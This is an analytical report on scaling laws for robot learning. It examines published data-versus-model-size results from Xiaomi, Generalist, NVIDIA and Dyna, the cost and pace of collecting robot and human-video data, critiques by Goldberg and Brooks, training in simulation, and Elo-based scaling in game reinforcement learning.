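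These are real attempts in unfamiliar rooms, which makes them better evidence than a curve of prediction error. But there are still few of them, and Xiaomi's account of this test doesn't state how many. If each model made 100 attempts, a success rate of 75 percent would have a standard error of more than 4 points, so the last increase, from 69 to 75 percent, could be partly luck. The overall upward trend is much less likely to be luck, because the rate rose at every step.

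Xiaomi also varied its data only by hours, so the experiment can't separate the value of more recordings from the value of recording in more places. Lin and colleagues found that the number of places matters more than the number of recordings.

### Whether data or model size is the tighter limit

Xiaomi calls data the primary bottleneck, mainly because prediction error differed more between amounts of data than between model sizes. In the runs on 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the error on held-out recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that the model was starting to memorise its training data, so Xiaomi stopped those runs early. The error kept falling in the runs on 10,000 and 20,000 hours.

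In the robot trials, bigger models also helped. Roughly doubling the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised the success rate by 14 points, about twice the average gain from doubling the data. The next doubling, to 10.5 billion, added 4 points, against 6 for the last doubling of the data. In storing shoes, the success rate rose from 58 to 75 to 92 percent as the model grew. The Decoder's headline, that more data beats bigger models, fairly summarises the error curves but not the trials.

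It is also unclear how the extra parameters helped. Between the two smaller models, the vision-language part grew from 2.1 to 4.4 billion parameters, while the part that generates movements grew only from 470 to 604 million. The bigger model therefore started out better at processing images and language, which may explain more of the 14-point gain than a greater capacity for learning movements does. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in Pour Water, where a larger visual encoder helped but a larger action network did not.

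Generalist seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Its post has a section entitled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", and its small models stopped improving even as they were given more data. But the two companies used very different ratios of data to model size. Xiaomi's models had between about 1,900 and 7,700 hours of recordings per billion parameters, while GEN-0's full collection comes to about 39,000 hours per billion for the 7-billion-parameter model and 270,000 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Both results fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which the size term dominates when a small model has a great deal of data and the data term dominates when a large model has little.

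Neither finding applies to all robot models. A company with 20,000 hours of data and a 5-billion-parameter model would probably gain from more of both, and one with 270,000 hours shouldn't train a 1-billion-parameter model on them. Generalist says its scaling laws can predict how best to divide compute between model size and data, but its post doesn't include a ratio that others could use, like the 20 tokens per parameter for text.

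### Forecasts that nobody has checked

Xiaomi (2026) says on its project page that success rises "steadily and predictably" with data and model size. The results support "steadily" but not "predictably", because Xiaomi fitted no formula and predicted no result in advance.

The published numbers allow a rough extrapolation to 100,000 hours. The failure rate was 47 percent with 2,500 hours, 31 percent with 10,000 and 25 percent with 20,000. These three points lie very close to a power law with an exponent of −0.30, so halving the failure rate takes ten times the data. At 100,000 hours, this curve gives a success rate of about 85 percent. A log-linear law, in which every doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points, fits almost as well and gives about 92 percent. Xiaomi has the recordings needed to test these predictions, but it reports the four-task test only for models pretrained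 on up to 20,000 hours.

That exponent may not hold for another robot. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) pretrained separate models on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours and tested them on a broad range of skills in unfamiliar conditions. On the robot for which it had less data, the success rates were 13.4, 21.0, 23.5 and 31.1 percent. Success did not plateau, but the failure rate fell with an exponent of only about −0.05 between the first and last points. At that pace, halving the failure rate would take around a million times the data. The tests were very different from Xiaomi's, and the larger runs also used more compute, so the gap doesn't mean that one model learns better. But it does mean that even where more data still helps, halving failures could take anything from ten times the data to an impossible amount.

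Generalist had a chance to test its law with GEN-1, which it trained on half a million hours of data. Its announcement reports higher success rates but doesn't compare the new error with a prediction from the old curve, and the training methods had also changed. According to IoT Tech News, the company has since pretrained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, and the error on held-out recordings has fallen throughout, which is evidence against an early plateau. Only Generalist can currently check whether the error fell as fast as the 2025 law implied, because the law's constants, the data and the models are not public. Xiaomi has promised to release its code and model checkpoints, which would let others repeat the robot trials. To repeat the data curve, they would also need the recordings, which Xiaomi has not promised to release.

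A proper forecast test is possible in this field. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the researchers studied world models, which predict what a robot will see after it acts. They fitted four formulas to part of their runs and compared each with results they had held out. The ordinary power law with a floor, L = E + A × C^α, where C is compute, had two to three times the forecast error of the best formula. That one lets the exponent itself change as compute grows:

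L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

The extra constant γ sets how fast the exponent changes, and when γ is zero the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The advantage held for recordings from a real robot and for a simulated kitchen. The forecasts were of prediction error rather than task success, so they are still some way from showing a buyer how well a robot will work. But the result is a reason for caution about GEN-0's formula, which has a constant exponent and no floor.

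## Learning dexterous hands from human video

The robots in the last two sections mostly used grippers, which open and close. A hand with fingers can use tongs or push the plunger of a syringe, but it is much harder to train, and there are few recordings of robots using such hands. Several companies are therefore training hands on first-person video of people at work. In February 2026, NVIDIA reported that prediction error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video, up to 20,000 hours. In August, Dyna Robotics reported a curve for prediction error that reached a million hours. Both companies present their results as scaling laws for robot skill, although the formulas they fitted describe prediction error.

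### Why hands are a harder test

A simple gripper needs only one command, the distance between its jaws. The Sharpa hand that NVIDIA used has 22 degrees of freedom, or separate joint movements. The fingers also have to change their grip without dropping the object. To unscrew a bottle cap, for example, a hand turns the cap, lets go, rotates back and grips again without knocking the bottle over.

Robot demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Dyna co-founder Jason Ma says in a Chinese-language interview with TMTPost, *对话Dyna Robotics*, that hands are much harder to teleoperate than grippers and difficult to teleoperate quickly. Developers can't download the data either, because there is no internet-scale collection of dexterous manipulation, as Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex*.

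People use their hands all day, so video of them could be plentiful, but most existing footage comes without data on how the fingers moved. Hoque and colleagues at Apple (2025) recorded 829 hours with a headset that tracks every joint of the hand as it films. Later that year, *OpenEgo* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2025) combined six public datasets but reached only 1,107 hours. In February 2026, *DreamDojo* described a world model trained on 44,000 hours. Dyna's million hours, six months later, is about 1,200 times Apple's total.

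### From a head camera to robot fingers

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The NVIDIA team collected 20,854 hours of video showing 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes, among them homes, flower shops and repair workshops. To turn this footage into training data, they reconstructed the movements in three steps:

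1. Software estimates how the head camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand in every frame.
2. The wrist's position is calculated relative to where it was at the start of a short sequence, so a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand.
3. An optimisation program finds the joint angles that bring the 22-joint robot hand closest to the person's hand, within the limits of the robot's joints.

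The result is noisy because the cameras move and the hand tracking has errors, so the team added Apple's 829 hours of video, which have more accurate tracking.

After this first stage, they trained the model on a much smaller dataset in which people and the robot performed similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. This "mid-training" covered 344 tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours from the robot. Finally, they post-trained the model on the task to be tested, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

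Human video alone gave better results than the small matched dataset alone on most tasks, and the two together did best. Zheng, Niu and colleagues report that the combination improved average success by 54 percent over a model with no pretraining. After only one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per object, the model trained on both scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles, while models that had skipped either earlier stage failed. However, mid-training had included folding a towel, according to NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) project page, so folding a shirt was not a completely new skill.

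The benefit also carried over to a different robot, the Unitree G1, whose three-fingered hand has only seven degrees of freedom. Success on two tasks was over 30 percentage points higher with human pretraining than without it. This is evidence that human video makes robot data more effective, but because the G1 still needed its own recordings in the mid-training stage, it doesn't show that human video can replace robot data.

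In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence found that pretraining on large and varied data from different robots can enable a model to learn from people, according to a summary by Zheng, Niu and colleagues. EgoScale's first stage used no robot data, so either varied robot data or a very large amount of human video may be enough for this transfer.

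### The 20,000-hour curve

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng, Niu and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They skipped mid-training for this comparison and went straight to post-training. Their five test tasks all require fingers:

- Roll up a T-shirt and put it in a basket.
- Separate one card from a tightly stacked deck and insert it in the holder of the right colour.
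- Pick up tongs and use them to move a piece of fruit.
- Unscrew the caps of four different bottles.
- Draw liquid from one tube with a syringe, inject it into another and throw the syringe away.

The average completion score rose at every step, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The team trained each policy twice and generally ran 10 trials per version. Each average therefore covers about 100 trials and has a standard error of at most about 0.05, so the overall rise is much too large to be luck.

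Completion scores include partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded in 71 percent of its attempts. A robot that lifts a single card but never files it gets 0.5, and one that only picks up the tongs gets 0.4.

The scaling law itself describes something different, the model's error in predicting human movements on 2,000 recordings kept out of training:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

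L is the mean squared error for wrist and hand movements, and D is the amount of human video. The law is log-linear, so each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The fit to five points has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The formula can't be right with D in hours, the unit the paper gives. The error would reach zero at just under 3,000 hours and be negative at 20,000, which is impossible for a squared error. The team presumably meant thousands of hours, which gives sensible values of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

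The log-linear law predicts zero error at around 3 million hours, so it has to fail somewhere before that. A power law drawn through the same two end values, with an exponent of about −0.16, stays within 3 percent of the log-linear line between them. At a million hours, however, the power law predicts an error of 0.008 and the log-linear law 0.003. The high R² is therefore no reason to trust a forecast that far out, and Zheng, Niu and colleagues, to their credit, don't make one.

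They write that they found "no evidence of diminishing returns", but that is true only per doubling of the data. The return per hour falls quickly. On their own formula, the last 10,000 hours lowered the error by only as much as the step from 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

### GR00T N1.7

NVIDIA then used the same video for GR00T N1.7, an openly available model for humanoid robots released in April 2026. With the release, NVIDIA (2026) advertised a "first-ever dexterity scaling law". The evidence for that law is the EgoScale experiment. N1.7 is a single model, so it adds no new points to the curve.

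It is also hard to tell how much the human video contributed, because the part of the model that processes images and language changed as well. NVIDIA says the pretraining data included about 32,000 hours of human video and real demonstrations, plus 8,000 hours from simulation. It reports improvements of 10 and 61 percent over the previous model, N1.6, on two versions of the DROID manipulation benchmark. But the model's documentation describes overall performance as "comparable" to N1.6 and credits the human video with better generalisation and instruction-following. A buyer who read only the announcement might expect a bigger improvement in hand skills than these results support.

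### Dyna's million hours

In a press release announcing DYNA-2, Dyna Robotics (2026) claimed that more pretraining alone raised success on precision manufacturing tasks "from 20% to 80–90%". The company's self-published technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, shows more mixed results than the press release suggests.

DYNA-2 is a world-action model that learns to predict both the next moments of video and the next movements. Dyna trained versions on 1,000 to 1 million hours of video, keeping the proportion from each source the same. Before any robot training, it measured how well each version predicted recorded movements in 39 robot tasks. It then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task, and tested it on real robots, some with grippers and others with five-fingered hands.

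| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

Dyna fitted power laws to both errors. The one for robot recordings is:

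L = 0.306 × D^−0.0713

Here D is in hours, and R² is 0.884. The exponent for human recordings is only −0.0184, with an R² of 0.919. Under the robot formula, each tenfold increase in data should cut the error by 15 percent, but the measured cuts were 3, 29 and 6 percent. Dyna notes a change between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, which fits badly with the claim in its press release that performance improves "smoothly and predictably". Four points are too few to tell whether the curve has a real step or one of the measurements is off.

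The average score rose at every stage, which is good evidence that more video helps. But much of the last increase probably comes from one task, the lockbox. If the 53 percent is a plain average of the 14 tasks, the lockbox's jump from 0 to 90 accounts for about 6 of the final 8 points, and the other 13 tasks improved by only about 2 points on average. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the lockbox scores up to 100,000 hours. An investor deciding whether to pay for 10 million hours, the company's next target, should want to know whether other tasks will jump in the same way or whether most have nearly stopped improving.

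The headline numbers also need qualifying. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, points out that the rise to 80–90 percent was on one manufacturing task, and that the bottle-cap task used about 10 minutes of robot data according to the technical report, but 13 according to the press release. Either is very little data for a pair of five-fingered hands, but the resulting score was 50 percent.

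Dyna Robotics also changed one of its claims within hours. The first release stated that DYNA-2 completed tasks 1.55 times as often as its predecessor, DYNA-1. According to the corrected release, both models complete 99.9 percent of tasks, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. The correction notice calls this "a minor text change", although it replaces a claim about completion with one about quality.

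Outsiders can't yet check the curve because Dyna has released no model weights, code or data. Dyna also designed, ran and scored the tests itself, as topicqueue observes. However, 27 of the 39 robot tasks come from a public dataset, so another laboratory with enough video could attempt a similar measurement. The Chinese company JD has reported a comparable result, also unverified. According to topicqueue, the scores of JD's robot kept rising as human video increased from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours.

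Dyna calls its result the first human-to-robot scaling law and, in the headline of its release, the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". NVIDIA had also claimed a first four months earlier. But Lin and colleagues had already fitted power laws to scores from real robots in 2024, using only demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper, and Generalist AI published its GEN-0 law in 2025. Dyna may well be the first in a narrower sense, for fitting a curve to errors on robot recordings after pretraining on human video alone, and so may NVIDIA, for fitting one to finger movements.

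### Dexterity or the prediction of human movement

NVIDIA's scaling law covers errors in predicting people's movements, and Dyna's covers those as well as errors in predicting recorded robot movements. Neither company fitted its law to how well a robot hand works. Dyna's labels come from wrist positions and grasp signals, according to topicqueue, so its error probably reveals little about individual fingers.

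A model's average error may not show how well it can do a dexterous task. Most of the time spent sorting a card goes on reaching and carrying, but success may depend on the fraction of a second in which the fingertips separate the card from the deck. A model that gets slightly better at reaching will have a lower average error but may still drop just as many cards. Video also doesn't record force or touch, so a model can match the position of a finger and still press too hard.

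Zheng, Niu and colleagues report that the error closely tracked the robot's scores across their five models, though they give no correlation coefficient in the text. The models differed only in the amount of pretraining data, and both measures improved with more data, so a close match was to be expected. It would be more convincing if the error also predicted which of two models would perform better when they had the same data but differed in some other way. Lin and colleagues made such a comparison for grippers, and the model with the lower error did worse on the real robot.

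Dyna's own results show that a model's error on human recordings can be a poor guide to its error on robot recordings. Dyna trained a model on 50,000 hours of video with movement labels, then added up to 50,000 hours without labels. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose slightly. The benefit was much smaller for a model that started with 250,000 labelled hours, where another 750,000 unlabelled hours lowered the robot error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

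Another of NVIDIA's experiments provides better evidence that human video teaches robots finger skills. The team pretrained one model on wrist movements alone and another on wrist movements and robot finger joints. The wrist-only model did poorly on every task, especially with tongs and cards, where it often gripped too weakly or closed the hand too early. A third model, trained to predict fingertip positions, did better on some tasks but was inconsistent, because small errors in position could turn into impossible joint angles.

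The rise in NVIDIA's completion scores from 0.30 to 0.71 is therefore the best evidence here that dexterity itself improves with more human video. But the robot had task-specific demonstrations for all five tasks, and evaluators used an image overlay to keep the starting positions consistent, so the scores don't show how well the hands would work in an unfamiliar room. Also, no one has used scores like these from smaller models to predict a larger model's score.

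Dyna, at least, won't get that evidence from commercial use soon. Ma told TMTPost that the company's work on hands is purely basic research, with no plans for deployment, because the hardware isn't ready.

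## Whether enough robot data can be gathered

Even if a scaling law holds, collecting the data it requires may be too expensive. By Xiaomi's figures, halving a robot's failures takes about ten times as much data, all of which someone has to record. In 2025, the roboticists Ken Goldberg and Rodney Brooks argued that the industry's approach would not produce capable general-purpose robots soon. Goldberg says there is far too little data, while Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind, because video leaves out touch and force.

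### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025) wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

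Goldberg took the first figure from a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and the editorial doesn't show the working. The conversion rates that Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, used for a similar estimate come close to reproducing it. They are 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words per minute. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens:

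20 trillion ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15.4 trillion words

15.4 trillion ÷ 300 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years

This reader never sleeps, so 100,000 years means about 877 million hours.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is a poor forecast of how much robot data will be needed. Nobody has shown that training a robot takes as many hours of recordings as training a language model takes hours of reading. An hour of reading is about 23,000 tokens, while an hour of robot data consists of images and joint positions, many of them nearly identical. Robot models also often start from a vision-language model, as Xiaomi's does, so they don't have to learn everything from robot data.

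Collection has also exceeded a year of data per year. GEN-0's 270,000 hours, announced three months after the editorial, equal 31 years of data, and Dyna's million hours equal 114 years. Goldberg would not count either as robot data, because he requires video paired with a robot's own motion commands. Such data are still scarce, at least in public datasets. In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI put the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks at 3,500 hours, or less than five months.

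Existing video can't easily fill the gap. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, which would cover only a third of the gap even if every minute showed useful hand movements. Recovering precise finger positions from flat images is also very hard. Tracking the fingers during filming, as Hoque and colleagues did, avoids that problem but requires paying for new recordings.

### What an hour of data costs

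In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of good, accessible text at about 300 trillion tokens, 1,000 times what GPT-3 used. Potter cites this figure in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), a survey of where robots might get their data instead.

Teleoperation produces the data that most closely matches what a robot can do, because the robot itself makes the movements. According to Potter, its biggest drawback is probably cost, since every recording needs both a robot and an operator, and only a fraction of the data is useful. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a state-funded centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots to produce about 100 usable hours of data a day. If all 70 work every day, each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of their time. The centre cost 200 million yuan ($29 million) to build.

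In San Francisco, the data company Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data from its robot operators, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*.

Equipment for collecting robot data is getting cheaper. Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*, a report on data collection in China, says teleoperation hardware could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes a setup with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The tabletop setup Plappert used at OpenAI around 2020 cost roughly ten times as much. Even with cheaper equipment, a person still has to operate the arm for every hour of data recorded.

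Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. Chinese companies pay people about 20 yuan ($3) an hour to collect such data, according to The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. This doesn't include the cost of equipment or processing.

First-person video has become cheaper still. The head of one data company told The Business Times that the price of raw footage had fallen from $6–10 an hour to $2–3 in a year. But much of that footage may be unusable. The founder of the annotation company Objectways says in Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (2026) that about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. A robotics executive in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* says each hour yields five usable minutes or less. At that rate, a usable hour would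 cost at least $24–36.

Preparing the footage can cost more than recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert who put preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, against about 100 yuan for capture. At about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, these prices give very different bills for 10 million hours, the amount Dyna wants to reach next:

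| Type of data | Price per hour | Cost of 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raw first-person video | $2–3 | $20–30 million |
| First-person video, captured and prepared | $87–116 | $0.9–1.2 billion |
| Teleoperated robot data | Up to $1,000 | Up to $10 billion |

Generalist AI raised $400 million in June 2026, as Dotson reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. That sum would easily buy the raw video but less than half of the prepared video. Preparation may become cheaper, since Xiaomi used a model to describe 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks.

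The cheapest hours of recording may also be the least useful for training robots. The head of one camera company told The Business Times that an assembly line may offer almost nothing new after a few days. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than repetition. Recording many people briefly is one way to get variety. *Egocentric-100K*, an open dataset of manual labour, has 100,405 hours at an average of about seven hours per worker, so it must include around 14,000 people.

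### Nineteen years at a constant rate

In November 2025, Generalist AI said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week to GEN-0's 270,000. If it continued at 10,000, reaching 10 million hours would take:

(10,000,000 − 270,000) ÷ 10,000 = 973 weeks, or about 19 years

At a constant weekly rate, the company would take nearly 1,700 years to match Goldberg's 877 million hours. If the rate doubled every year, the company would reach 10 million hours in less than four years and 877 million in about ten.

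Generalist AI said its data collection was accelerating. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, according to Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*. That is an increase of at least 230,000 hours in about five months, or a little over 10,000 a week. The public figures therefore support the stated rate but don't show it rising.

Others collect data faster. Yang reports that the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people. At that rate, it would take about five years to collect 10 million usable hours, or about ten if only half the video is usable. Micro1's head of robotics data thinks robots need "probably billions of hours", though his company sells this data.

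China opened 70 robot-training centres in 2026 and plans 40 more for 2027, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Antrenori de roboți”. Oamenii sunt plătiți și cu 12 dolari pe zi*. If each of the 70 matched Wuhan's output, together they would produce about 2.6 million usable hours of data a year, split among many owners and types of robot.

Collecting 10 million hours of some kind of data looks feasible within a few years, but it is less clear that it would be worth the money. Under Dyna's formula for robot recordings, going from 1 million to 10 million hours cuts the prediction error by 15 percent. Going from 1 million to 877 million would cut it by 38 percent, if a curve fitted to four points held that far. Better data or a better training method might achieve the same reduction for much less money.

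### Data from robots at work

Goldberg's remedy is to make robots useful before they are general. He accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually outperform hand-designed systems, but he doubts that investors will wait. In the meantime, he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as programs that plan a collision-free path or calculate the joint angles that put a gripper in the right place. Engineers can test and replace each of these parts separately. This could make a robot reliable enough to sell, and the robot would then record data as it worked.

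Goldberg's main evidence is Ambi's machines, which sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years of data, or about 7 seconds per parcel. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person to help. Goldberg says the data also helped Ambi develop machines that stack parcels, a different skill. His other example is the robot-taxi company Waymo, although he says he has only been told that it combines the two approaches.

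These results come from commercial use, which makes this reply stronger than most, but the jobs are narrow, and the move from sorting parcels to general-purpose work is still only planned. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described the difficulty to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots need data to do useful work but have to do useful work to collect it. The manager of a Beijing training centre told The Standard that China had shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and that fewer than 5 percent of them could do practical tasks on a production line.

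A thousand robots working eight hours a day would still record 2.9 million hours a year, more than five times GEN-0's stated rate. But if they all did the same job, most of those hours would be repetitive. Goldberg gives this as one reason factories save so little of the data their existing robots produce.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks's objection would apply even to a billion hours of video. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that in each of machine learning's successes with speech, images and text, engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept the important information. Speech recognition, for example, uses methods from the telephone industry, which had worked out how much of a voice a listener needs to understand it. People have long recorded and transmitted speech, images and text, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it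 back.

Brooks then argues that hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she failed several times and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" and expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to defend that choice to investors who prefer humanoids.

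The match demonstration shows that fingertip touch makes a delicate task much faster and more reliable, which may decide whether a robot is worth buying. It doesn't show that the task is impossible without fingertip touch, because the woman did light the match, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Robots trained mainly on human movements have also made progress. GEN-1's pretraining data came from wearable grippers that record small movements and images, Digitec reports. Bai (2026), in *Il robot che ha piegato 200 scatole di fila senza sbagliare una*, reports that GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success on a set of simple tasks, up from 64 percent for GEN-0. These are the company's own figures for tasks such as folding boxes, and Brooks accepts that simple grasps and centimetre precision are enough for folding towels. EgoScale's work with cards and syringes is a better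 counterexample because it required fingers, but its average score was 0.71 with partial credit. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says that current models are still far from reliably performing long tasks that involve force, such as replacing a light switch.

Another reply is to record the missing information. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, and the robot hand copies the person's movements and records what its touch sensors detect. The person also feels some of the force at the joints.

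Companies have started to collect force data too. At the Beijing centre described in The Standard, the teleoperation equipment records grip force. Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* includes a first-hand account by someone who squeezed a tube of toothpaste 240 times a day with electrodes on the fingers and forearm, while the equipment recorded muscle activity and finger pressure. Neither account describes a robot that performs better because of such data, so this reply is still based mostly on plans. Collecting force data would also make Goldberg's problem worse. The Business Times notes that gloves and touch sensors cost more than a phone on a headband and are harder to distribute widely. A company with a fixed budget would therefore get fewer hours.

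### Practice in simulation

Simulated robots don't need operators, and they can practise much faster than real ones. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), describes robotics as "science rich and data poor" and expects it to follow the path of language models, starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning. Imitation gives a robot basic competence, but he thinks it won't make the robot reliable, and people can't keep correcting the robot by hand for every new task. Reinforcement learning would penalise a policy that can't recover from its own mistakes. He proposes going from "real to (traditional) sim to real", where developers reproduce a real situation in a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there and then return it to the robot.

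This already works for walking. Understanding AI reports that almost every company building a humanoid teaches it to walk in simulation, and that one, Figure, got years of simulated experience in a few hours. Manipulation is harder because a policy that moves at random may never succeed, which leaves nothing to reward. In a 2017 experiment on hammering a nail in simulation, rewarding only success did not work. Training took 50 hours with extra rewards for intermediate steps, but about six hours with 25 human demonstrations, which also led to better technique. This result supports Vedder's order of training, but it isn't evidence that the policy would transfer to a real robot.

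Goldberg expects simulation to fail at transfer to real robots. An error of less than a millimetre in how a gripper meets a glass can make the robot drop it. The best evidence against Goldberg's view so far comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which trained its MolmoBot models entirely in simulation. On real robots, the models can move objects, open drawers and operate doors, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

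MolmoBot was trained on 5,704 hours of data from 94,200 simulated environments, far less than the human video collections. Understanding AI describes the results as promising but narrow. The researchers did not try inserting parts or handling cloth, rope or food, tasks that simulators reproduce less well. A program also generated the movements in the data, so MolmoBot is evidence that skills can transfer from simulation, but not that reinforcement learning would produce them. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed for its article were doubtful about simulation for manipulation.

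It is also unclear how realistic a simulator has to be. *Reticulating Splines*, a post about control theory on the blog argmin, concludes that "no one knows" and gives an example from autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one. If that were also true of some manipulation tasks, Goldberg's objection would matter less for them.

Vedder's full proposal is still a research programme, but companies are investing in it. In July 2026, World Labs acquired SceniX, a company that turns real tasks into simulated ones for training and testing robots. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presents this conversion as a way to get many practice environments from one physical task. However, setting up one realistic scene from photographs can take over an hour, according to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World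 Deployment*. Copying as many real scenes as Ai2 generated by program would take 94,200 hours at an hour each, so developers would need to automate the copying or create many variations from each scene.

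## Reinforcement learning in games and simulated environments

In simulated games, a single researcher can train hundreds of agents on rented hardware and test each one thousands of times. Data is plentiful, and the difficulty has been finding a performance measure that rises smoothly with compute. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the most complete study so far in October 2026. It adapts a rating system from chess, and its forecasts were good at ten times the compute of the fitted runs but noticeably too high at a hundred times.

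### Why reward is a poor measure

The usual score in reinforcement learning is the mean episode return, the total reward an agent collects in one attempt, averaged over many attempts. In Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 points for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use this game to show why returns are hard to forecast. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more skill to average 15 or 20. Its return can therefore stall and then jump even while its skill grows steadily.

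The scale is also arbitrary, unlike that of a language model's loss. If the designers had set the bonus at 50 points, the same agents playing the same way would have produced a curve of a different shape.

### Ratings from board games

Two-player games offer a better measure, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score of player i against player j, with a draw counting as half a win:

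E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64 percent, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents used AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself, searches through possible moves to find stronger ones, and learns from the result. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 500 points.

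This log-linear law is equivalent to a power law. The Elo system assumes that each player has a strength γ and that player i's expected score against player j is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). The rating is 400 × log10(γ), so a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute means that strength grows as compute to the power 500/400, or 1.25.

Jones compared this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. That corresponds to 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, which *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses as a reference slope for independent sampling. The Hex agents did slightly better, at 500 points per tenfold increase, which implies a 70 percent win rate with twice the compute.

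Jones also tested whether curves fitted to small boards could predict the curves for larger boards, up to 9 by 9. They did, and the error shrank as the fit included more board sizes. Zheng and colleagues overlook this test when they list the study among those that did not validate their predictions. However, Jones was predicting results on harder versions of the game, not the results of a larger run on the same board.

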